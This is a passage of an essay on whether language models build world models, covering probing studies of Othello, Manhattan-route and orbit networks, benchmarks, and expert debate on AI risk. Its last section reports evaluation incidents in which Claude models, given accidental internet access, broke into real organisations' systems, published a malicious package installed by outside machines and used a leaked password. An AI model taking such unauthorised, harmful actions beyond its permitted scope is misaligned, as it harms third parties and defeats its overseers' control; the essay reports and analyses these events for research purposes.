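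Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that determines which game's rules the model applies. They took openings possible in both games and measured the probability the model gave to next moves legal in only one. Before intervention, 48% of that probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%.

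This goes beyond a static record, because the network must apply one set of rules or the other to get from the moves to the board. It still isn't a predictive model in the full sense. The network applies the rules to moves already made, and nobody has shown that it works out the board that would follow each possible next move. Chawla and colleagues make the same distinction and claim only that the network represents the current state.

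Cao and colleagues looked for the rules themselves in the activations. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, because it traps nothing or because it is the other player's turn. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell these three violations apart. A cruder method, which needed no labelled examples, measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detecting an illegal move after it has been made doesn't require foreseeing what a move would do, and Cao and colleagues left for future work whether the network uses this information.

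Poker adds uncertainty, because players can't see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 98% of the time. Its estimates of a player's chance of winning were much less precise, with a correlation of 0.59 with the true chance, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. A chance of winning concerns the future, so this is a step towards a predictive model, but it isn't a prediction of what would happen if the player raised or folded. The probes also don't show whether the network uses either kind of information.

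### From games to ordinary text

Language models learn from text about so many subjects that researchers can't compare their activations with a complete record of the world, but they can check particular facts. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of language models. Chawla and colleagues cite this as a sign that the Othello result holds more generally.

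The map may be less impressive than it looks. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, mention older research that found geographical structure simply in which words appear together. One study found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A network that tracked only word use could therefore form a rough map as a by-product, as Williams warned. Probes alone also can't show that the model uses the map.

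Tehenan and colleagues tested whether a version of the language model Llama 3.2 uses its representations of simpler spatial facts. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes recovered the relations from the model's activations almost perfectly. When the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, combining the directions for "above" and "right" gave a direction about 7 degrees from the one for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full space, the two were 67 degrees apart.

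The researchers then added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked where the object was. The answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases. The intervention always worked for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

This is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions. The researchers made the change just before the model produced its answer, and the answer was the name of the relation. They may have made the model more likely to produce the word "above" without changing its representation of the cup's position. A better test would be to ask the model something that follows from the position, such as which object would get wet if the ceiling leaked. The Othello experiments pass this kind of test, since changing D5 affects the probability of moves on other squares. At best, Tehenan and colleagues found a state representation of a motionless scene.

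Computer programs are a useful middle case between games and ordinary text, because they describe actions whose results researchers can calculate. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on 500,000 short programs for a robot on a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each program came with grids showing the states before and after it ran, but not the states in between. They found that a probe could read these intermediate states from the model's activations.

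The result is a problem for Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained on code couldn't learn what programs do. The grids are only more text, like the tests that programmers publish, which weakens the reply they could make that the grids supplied the meaning. The robot's state changes with each instruction, so the model has something like a running record of a process. But tracking the effects of instructions already in the text, as with the Othello board, isn't the same as comparing the effects of instructions the model might write next. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model relies on the record.

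Following a story requires similar tracking. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) generated short stories in which people move objects between places, then asked language models and 48 people where one object ended up. When people answered in their own words, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complicated ones they read. Two models with about 70 billion weights were nearly perfect throughout. Much smaller models did well when the researchers only compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and one with 410 million weights matched people. Models could also track objects with made-up names, so their answers didn't depend only on where such things are usually kept.

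This experiment tested behaviour, so it doesn't show what is inside the models. Drożdż and Heilbron always asked where an object was and never what a place contained, so a model might answer by finding the last sentence in which someone moves the object. They note that earlier tests that asked what boxes contained were much harder, and that text-only models with up to 175 billion weights had failed them. They also describe an early probing study that seemed to find the states of objects in a model's activations, until other researchers showed that most of its accuracy came from trivial cases.

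### Do networks have parts that work like symbols?

To follow a story, a model has to track which object is where, and separate directions for "key", "coin", "drawer" and "shelf" aren't enough for this. If all four are active, the key could be in the drawer and the coin on the shelf, or the other way round. The model also has to bind each object to its place. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem with "Jerry loves Paul", since a collection of active concepts alone doesn't determine who loves whom.

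Language models can learn at least a simple form of variable binding, such as linking the value "painting" to the variable "Box 0", without anyone building in machinery for it. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, researchers have identified circuits in ordinary language models that track which object is in which box when nothing moves, and further training strengthened the same circuits.

The clearest picture of how such a binding might look comes again from Othello. A linear probe for the board needs 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. On the face of it, the directions for "D5 is mine" and "E4 is mine" could be entirely unrelated, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's separate units for the two sentences about Jerry and Paul. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*,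 found that they aren't. The code breaks down into a list of numbers for each square, a list for each colour, and one shared operation that binds them. In outline, the board is a sum over squares,

board = Σ B(**s**ᵢ, **c**ᵢ)

where **s**ᵢ stands for square i, **c**ᵢ for its contents, and B for the binding operation. Lee and colleagues could recover the ordinary linear probes from these ingredients.

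This is essentially the structure Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. He hadn't shown that a network would learn it from examples, but Othello-GPT apparently did learn it. Fodor's side could still reply that nothing guaranteed this outcome. They could also ask whether the network uses the parts separately, because the interventions on Othello-GPT changed whole combinations, such as "D5 is mine".

Othello-GPT's heuristics give defenders of symbols a better reply. A symbolic program for Othello would have one rule for capturing discs and apply it to any line of squares, with the squares as variables. Many of Othello-GPT's rules are tied to particular squares, like the one for A4, B4, C4 and D4, and the network needs another rule for the next column. Its record of the board has parts that recombine, but much of the processing that relies on the record doesn't exploit this structure. Othello-GPT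 therefore meets the demand for symbolic representations much better than the demand for symbolic rules.

### Maps that a model builds but doesn't use

Language models can also represent things that first appear in a prompt. Researchers test this by arranging the names of fruits on a grid, moving at random between neighbouring squares, and giving the model the list of fruits along the way. After enough steps, the model's activations for the fruits become arranged like the grid, although the prompt never describes it.

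Lepori and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models often can't use this layout. The researchers gave them a few pairs of fruits, all two squares apart in the same direction, then asked for the partner of another fruit. A map of the layout is enough to find the answer, but the models mostly failed, though the most advanced ones did somewhat better. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" and say they are not world models.

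In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found a way to make models use the map. They put up to 32 complete examples in the prompt before the real problem, each with its own walk, question and answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so a model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families.

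Probes could read the map equally well with and without examples in the prompt, which suggests that the examples don't help by improving the map. With examples, the map moved to a different set of directions in activation space, nearly at right angles to the old ones. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the activations and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt included examples, so the model was relying on the map more.

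The map is a state representation, since it records only which fruit is next to which. Using it to find what lies two squares away is a small step towards prediction. But a probe gives nearly the same reading whether or not the model uses the map, so recovering places and dates from a language model with probes doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Brooks's remark about the mind of the observer fits an inert map quite well. The network contains the information, but only the researcher uses it, so by the ordinary standard it isn't a representation. When the prompt includes examples, the network uses the information without any change to its weights.

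## Do successful models have a coherent picture of the world or many rules of thumb?

Othello-GPT nearly always predicts a legal move, partly by using local heuristics. Legal moves are therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model, and in some games they are almost no evidence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a good test has to look further ahead than the next move.

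### Two tests on a small map

Suppose junctions A, B, C and D lie from west to east along one road. A taxi starting at A can reach B by driving east once, or east twice and then west. A network that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "east, east" after the short route but not after the long one, it is treating B as two different places. Vafa and colleagues call this test sequence compression. The score is roughly the share of cases in which the network treats two such routes alike.

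Their test of sequence distinction checks whether the network treats different places differently. The taxi can go east or west from both B and C, so the next turn can't tell them apart. But it can go east twice from B and only once from C. Let T be the continuations that are legal from B but fail from C at their last step, such as "east, east". Let N be the continuations that the network allows after a route to B but not after a route to C. Then

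recall = |T ∩ N| / |T|

A network that allowed the same continuations from both junctions would score zero. A separate precision score measures how many of the differences in the network's predictions are real.

### Manhattan by taxi

Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on Manhattan, represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained three networks on routes written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, without giving them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some variation, and the third from random wandering. All three gave valid directions between new pairs of junctions at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

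The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
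| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa describes the test as closing 1% of the streets, but in the published version the 1% is the chance of a forced detour at each turn. The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns, so about a third of the routes would have included at least one detour. Since the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

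The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's directions. The best-known map, from the network trained on random wandering, contains streets labelled north-west that run east, and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says the AI was essentially reconstructing the map at every turn.

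For that network, he seems to have been wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked at its activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They could read the taxi's current junction correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the junctions. To test whether the network uses this information, they stopped the taxi at a junction X, one move from its goal, and edited the activations h:

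h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here u_X and u_T are the directions that stand for X and for another junction, T. T is also one move from the goal but requires a different turn. After the edit, the network chose the correct turn for T in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in 8% of cases when the researchers used directions for random junctions, and never without an edit.

The network gave impossible directions because it represents thousands of junctions in only a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. When the taxi is on a long route and still far from its destination, which is rare in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the code for another junction can become dominant. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other junction. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

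This also casts doubt on the compression test. The two routes in each pair led to the same junction, and the activations showed that junction correctly for both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The network went wrong on the difficult continuations. A low compression score may therefore mean that a network has a good map but uses it unreliably.

The original verdict does hold for the two networks trained on shortest routes. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of the junctions from one network and 17.1% from the other. Both had learned a kind of compass that pointed towards the goal, which is enough to give good directions as long as nothing goes wrong. Random routes approach each junction from many sides and show where every street leads, which shortest routes don't. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction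 Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network drew a more accurate map when it also had to predict its own next internal state.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A world model should also help with tasks other than the one a network was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

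In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using geometric rules such as that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those rules with a law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to cannonballs and to the tides.

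To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to output forces. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. The software found a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so it didn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The software recovered Newton's law from that method's answers every time.

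*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a comparison by Jacob Andreas of MIT between an orrery, which is a mechanical model of the solar system, and a simulator that calculates forces. The orrery shows where the planets will be on a given day, but only the simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. The orbit network was more like the orrery.

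However, part of its trouble came from how the researchers had written the data. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and an untrained network has no information about which bins are neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the trained network had never properly learned this, and without distances it could hardly calculate gravity. They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network's activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly when it had 100 past positions to work from, but encoded the force almost perfectly instead when it had only the last two.

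A network can arrive at either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how much of an orbit's history it can use. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem in which every sun has the same mass. They relied on probes, which showed that the force was present in the network but not that the network could apply it to a new task. The networks with more history also predicted orbits more accurately. If training rewards only prediction, it does little to push a network toward Newton's law.

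### Are rules of thumb good enough?

Defenders of language models can reply that people rely on rules of thumb too. Kepler predicted orbits without knowing about gravity, and farmers bred better animals long before Gregor Mendel discovered the laws of inheritance. Many people can drive to work every day but couldn't draw an accurate map of the route. This is a good reply to the claim that relying on rules of thumb rules out intelligence. But drivers can usually find another way when a road is closed, while the network trained on shortest routes usually failed after one forced turn.

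A task may also require only a partial model. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues trained one network further to output the Othello board. Even when it put discs in the wrong places, its board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so it had kept the information that mattered for predicting moves. This partial record was still useful for other tasks. After training on Othello games, one network learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same design without that training. Partial models are a problem mainly when people assume they are complete, for instance when using a network to discover new physics.

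### Do the failures persist in large models?

The Manhattan and orbit networks were small and learned from one kind of data, so large language models might not have the same faults. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues could be true, so it scored only 21% on compression.

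In the orbit study, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten values were forces. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

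Tests from 2026 still find incoherence, mostly in longer or more complicated problems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can follow a long series of changes to variables, as in a computer program. Recent Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when each change simply gave a variable a new value, such as x = 4. They did much worse when the new value depended on an old one, as in x = x + 5, or when two variables swapped values. Their accuracy fell as the sequences grew longer, almost to zero on the hardest problems. A person without a notepad would also lose track, and a model that can run code could use a short program instead. The failure shows that the models can't reliably track a long series of changes without such tools, but they may still have learned the rules correctly.

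*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability judgments fit together. Suppose a model says there is a 30% chance of rain, and that a train has a 50% chance of being late in the rain and a 10% chance otherwise. It should then give the train a 22% chance of being late overall, because

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If a model says 40% when asked directly for a probability, but its other answers imply a different number, its judgments contradict each other. Across seven leading models, coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent contradictions were a sign that the model was also wrong about the facts, but were unrelated to how long it reasoned. People often contradict themselves too, but a model's contradictions matter to anyone who relies on its forecasts.

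Language models also struggle to predict the results of physical actions. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey published in June, leading models did little better than guessing at predicting several steps ahead in tasks that involve a body, while people were highly accurate. In November, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could write explicit models of games and everyday situations, with possible actions and the probability of each result. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5, but both fell well short of the reference models. The tests were run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results probably understate what GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the others can do.

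These tests show that a very capable model can still lose track of a situation or contradict itself. None of the tests repeats the Manhattan or orbit experiment on a current model, so we can't conclude from them that the same failures persist.

### The argument from achievement

Some sceptics had a more general explanation for such failures. Mitchell reports that Subbarao Kambhampati and others attribute the success of language models mainly to "approximate retrieval" from memorised training data. If so, the models should fail at long, original reasoning, because there is nothing suitable to retrieve. Errors should also build up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 500-step argument has less than a 1% chance of being right throughout.

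In 2026, AI systems did what this view implied they couldn't. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer has checked it. In December, Anthropic posted an internal model's proof settling the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model settled it by constructing an operator that doesn't, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the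 invariant subspace problem?* in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

These proofs refute the claim that such systems can only retrieve or lightly rearrange published solutions. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Whoever is right, the invariant subspace proof is enough to refute this claim. The proofs also refute the claim that accumulating errors make long reasoning impossible. The calculation about 500 steps assumes that nobody notices a mistake, but a system can check its work, abandon a bad approach and try another.

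The proofs don't refute every sceptical claim. Mitchell quotes Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as saying that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Current models have had a lot of other training, so strictly speaking the proofs don't test this claim. Nor do they show that a model has a coherent picture of the physical world. The Navier–Stokes equations are written down in full, so someone can prove a theorem about them without being able to predict what happens when a cup falls off a table.

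The proofs also don't show whether the models reason with one coherent picture or with many heuristics. Human mathematicians use heuristics to decide what to try, and a proof checker catches the mistakes. Ten thousand agents can fail many times and still find a proof. The models might therefore be doing sophisticated pattern matching, but if so, we can no longer expect a system to fail at hard problems just because it matches patterns.

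### A correct model without understanding

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a perfect world model wouldn't amount to human-level understanding. They use "world model" to mean internal states that track objects and the rules by which they change. They don't claim that AI can't understand.

Their best example, taken from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can travel around the network repeatedly. Someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the entrance, and the network tests whether 641 is divisible by smaller numbers. If it finds a divisor, a certain line of dominoes falls. If someone asks why that line never falls, a model that tracks every domino can answer that none of the neighbouring dominoes fell either, but the better answer is that 641 is prime.

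Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics. Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know whether each step of a proof is valid and also why the steps come in that order. The mathematician Don Zagier, for example, published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Many mathematicians can easily check it but struggle to understand it. Gupta and Pruthi also follow Karl Popper in arguing that picturing electrons jumping between fixed orbits isn't enough to understand Niels Bohr's model of the atom. A person also needs to know that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

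One reply is that a world model could include a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a model can contain any abstraction, defenders of the theory can explain away every failure, which makes the theory uninformative. This answer seems too quick, because researchers can test whether a particular network contains a state for primality. They could look for the state with a probe, change it, and see whether the network then predicts that a different line of dominoes will fall. But Gupta and Pruthi are right that finding a record of the dominoes in a network wouldn't show that it represents primality, just as finding a record of the Othello board doesn't show that a network represents what makes a move good.

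Their argument is also a caution about machine-checked proofs. A proof checker confirms every step without understanding any of them in Poincaré's sense. The system that found the proof did more, because it had to choose which steps to try. Choosing steps is at least part of what Poincaré wanted. But a correct proof alone doesn't show whether the system could explain the proof's main idea or use it on another problem.

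### Heuristics and Brooks's layers

A network that works by many heuristics resembles one of Brooks's robots. Both combine simple processes that run in parallel, without a central reasoner. The Manhattan network trained on random wandering also kept working when it lost a part, as Brooks wanted his robots to do. It has one mechanism that favours legal turns and another, the goal compass, that favours turns towards the goal. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the goal compass, the network still made legal turns but struggled badly to reach distant destinations. Brooks's robot Allen would likewise have kept avoiding people if its explore layer had failed.

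But Brooks's layers were separate circuits, and he tested each one in a real building before adding the next. A network's heuristics come from whatever happened to work on its training data. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify skin lesions as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions more often included one. Another network played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Heuristics in a network also share activations, so they can interfere with one another, as the overlapping codes for Manhattan's junctions did.

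The most important difference between Allen and the Manhattan networks is that Allen got a new sonar reading every second, so it could handle a person stepping in front of it. The networks received only a list of turns, so nothing from outside could correct them once they had lost their place. Coding agents regain some of Allen's robustness by running tests and rereading files, and a proof checker provides a similar check in mathematics, but a chatbot that gives directions from memory has no such check.

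## How do views on representation shape views on the dangers of AI?

In public debate, a view about what is inside a language model often comes with a view about how dangerous it is. The sceptics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model has learned only surface statistics.
2. A system with only surface statistics has no plans or aims of its own.
3. A system with no plans or aims of its own can't escape human control.
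4. So people should worry about misuse, errors, harm to workers and hype, and not about losing control of AI.

Their opponents argue as follows:

1. A language model has a world model.
2. A system with a world model can work out what its actions would lead to, including how people would react, so it can plan and deceive.
3. A system that can plan and deceive may turn these abilities against the people in charge of it.
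4. So loss of control is a serious danger.

Big Think's *Do AI models reason or regurgitate?* makes the second argument in almost this form. It warns that the phrase "stochastic parrots" gives people a false sense of security about superintelligence, and it cites the Othello experiments as evidence that language models build world models. It wrongly says that the network learned from a description of the rules, when the network was given only lists of moves. The experiments support the first premise, at least for one small network, but they have no bearing on whether such a network would deceive anyone.

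The sceptics' argument is usually less explicit, but a recent review shows which harms people emphasise when they doubt that language models have minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, including risks to people's knowledge, emotions and independence, and to institutions. Yet Freire and colleagues also describe some AI systems as "agentic tools", which pursue goals with some autonomy but without human-like intentions. So even people who doubt that AI systems have minds can reject the sceptics' second premise.

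### Four combinations of views

In June 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, talked to Geoffrey Hinton about the dangers of AI. Ng reported that they both thought AI models understand the world, and that agreeing on technical questions like this one should help researchers agree about the risks.

It didn't have that effect on Ng and Hinton. In December 2023 Ng described trying to get GPT-4 to destroy humanity. He gave it a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most of them. GPT-4 never used the function, and suggested things like a publicity campaign instead. A year later, Hinton told the BBC there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years.

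Those who doubt that language models understand the world also disagree with each other about the dangers of AI. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Emily Bender and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, extends this argument into an attack on AI hype.

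The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the letter. That month he wrote that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, and that he was more worried about mediocre, unreliable AI in wide use. In June 2025 he argued that language models had a basic flaw, which was their failure to form robust models of the world. This flaw, which reassures others, is therefore one of his main reasons for concern.

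| | High concern | Low concern about AI taking control |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models understand the world** | Hinton: they understand (June 2023); 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years (December 2024) | Ng: they understand (June 2023); GPT-4 would not start a pretend nuclear war (December 2023) |
| **They don't, or not well enough** | Marcus: unreliable AI in wide use is dangerous (March 2023); models of the world aren't robust (June 2025) | Bender: the harm comes from what companies do (March 2023); LeCun: less than a 1% chance of doom (2023) |

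The table shows that neither conclusion follows from a view about representation alone. However, Marcus is an imperfect example, because he mainly worries about what people will do with bad AI and what will happen when they rely on it. Someone could share those worries and still think a machine will never seize power.

Yann LeCun is unworried about AI, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites his 2023 estimate of the risk as one extreme of expert opinion. He thinks language models lack adequate world models, but that isn't his main reason for being unworried, since he wants to build machines that have them. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, and that social animals like us have one because of evolution. If they are right, even a machine with an excellent world model would not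 necessarily have that drive.

Brooks came closer to the sceptics' argument. In a 2014 essay he called AI a tool rather than a threat, and wrote that a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, the ability to manipulate things better than people can, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He thought all of this was very far off. But he had spent years arguing that a machine could be competent without a central model, so the lack of one wouldn't prove that a machine is harmless. In 2017 he added an argument that doesn't depend on representation. He wrote that dangerous machines wouldn't arrive without warning, because people would first have to deal with less intelligent and less hostile ones.

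In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects spread slowly because organisations take time to adapt. Their position depends mostly on something other than representation. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it, so they could accept that a language model has a detailed world model and still expect people to stay in control.

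Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite view of the danger in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing their inner workings. They also argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will make it pursue goals, which probably won't be the ones its developers intended. When they say a system "wants" something, they mainly mean that it behaves in a certain way. A chess program, for example, acts as if it wants to win because it finds an answer to whatever its opponent tries. They think the danger comes from a system's goals, though a world model would make the system more effective at pursuing them.

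### Can a system cause harm without representing anything?

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. The copies piled up, and thousands of machines slowed down or stopped working. Morris had lost control of the program, even though it had no model of the network or the people who ran it.

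A system that relies on simple rules or surface statistics can steer towards a goal without a world model, whoever chose the goal. The insect-inspired method for navigating houses always reached its destination without a map, and the Manhattan networks trained on shortest routes had a kind of compass that pointed towards the goal. So the sceptics' second premise is false as it stands. Their third premise is also false if "escaping control" includes what happened to Morris.

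A lasting takeover is harder, because people fight back. Administrators cleared Morris's program off their machines within days, and it couldn't change its approach in response. Kirsh put predicting other agents' behaviour first on his list of things a system can't do just by reacting to its situation. So a better version of the sceptics' argument is that a system with no predictive model is unlikely to win a long contest with people trying to stop it.

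Even that isn't certain. Bacteria have evolved resistance to one antibiotic after another without representing anything about doctors. A huge number of attempts, of which only the successful survive, can sometimes substitute for prediction. But this usually takes many failures, which people would have a chance to notice. A predictive model matters because it lets a system make its mistakes in simulation, where nobody else can see them, as Craik's engineer does with the bridge.

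### Does a world model bring goals with it?

Othello-GPT is a good reason to think that representing the world doesn't by itself give a system goals. The version trained on random legal moves represented the board accurately, but it had no tendency to play well, because nothing in its training rewarded winning.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues also does not show that anything with a predictive model will have goals. A weather forecasting program, for example, predicts storms but has no goals.

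Philosophers who accept that language models represent the world often don't go on to claim that the models have aims. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that these models satisfy the main conditions for representation, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act. On this account, whether a model has beliefs and desires depends crucially on whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Language models' behaviour in games suggests that their outputs might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the evidence decisive.

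Defenders of the second argument can reasonably reply that developers supply the goals. Developers train language models to complete long tasks and then tell them which ones to complete. An agent with an assigned goal can still be dangerous if it pursues the goal in ways that nobody wanted. This argument is better than the original, but the danger now comes from training rather than representation.

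The original argument's second premise also has a gap. Deceiving someone requires predicting how they would respond to a false statement, but most of the evidence from inside language models supports only the weaker claim that they keep a record of how things are now. So the experiments with probes and interventions don't yet show that language models have the kind of world model the argument requires. The best evidence that the models can plan comes from their behavior.

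### What happened when Claude left the simulation?

Some of that evidence comes from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to break into a target computer and find a secret piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

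In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package under a name that someone at the fictional target company would supposedly install. It needed an account on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and briefly searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

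Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

In one test, researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1% of them that way. It could recognise the evidence, but its earlier actions and writing biased its interpretation.

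The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but with or without it, the model acted outside the test about 45% of the time. Only a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

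In a second incident, an unreleased research model did test whether its surroundings were real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then broke into another organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

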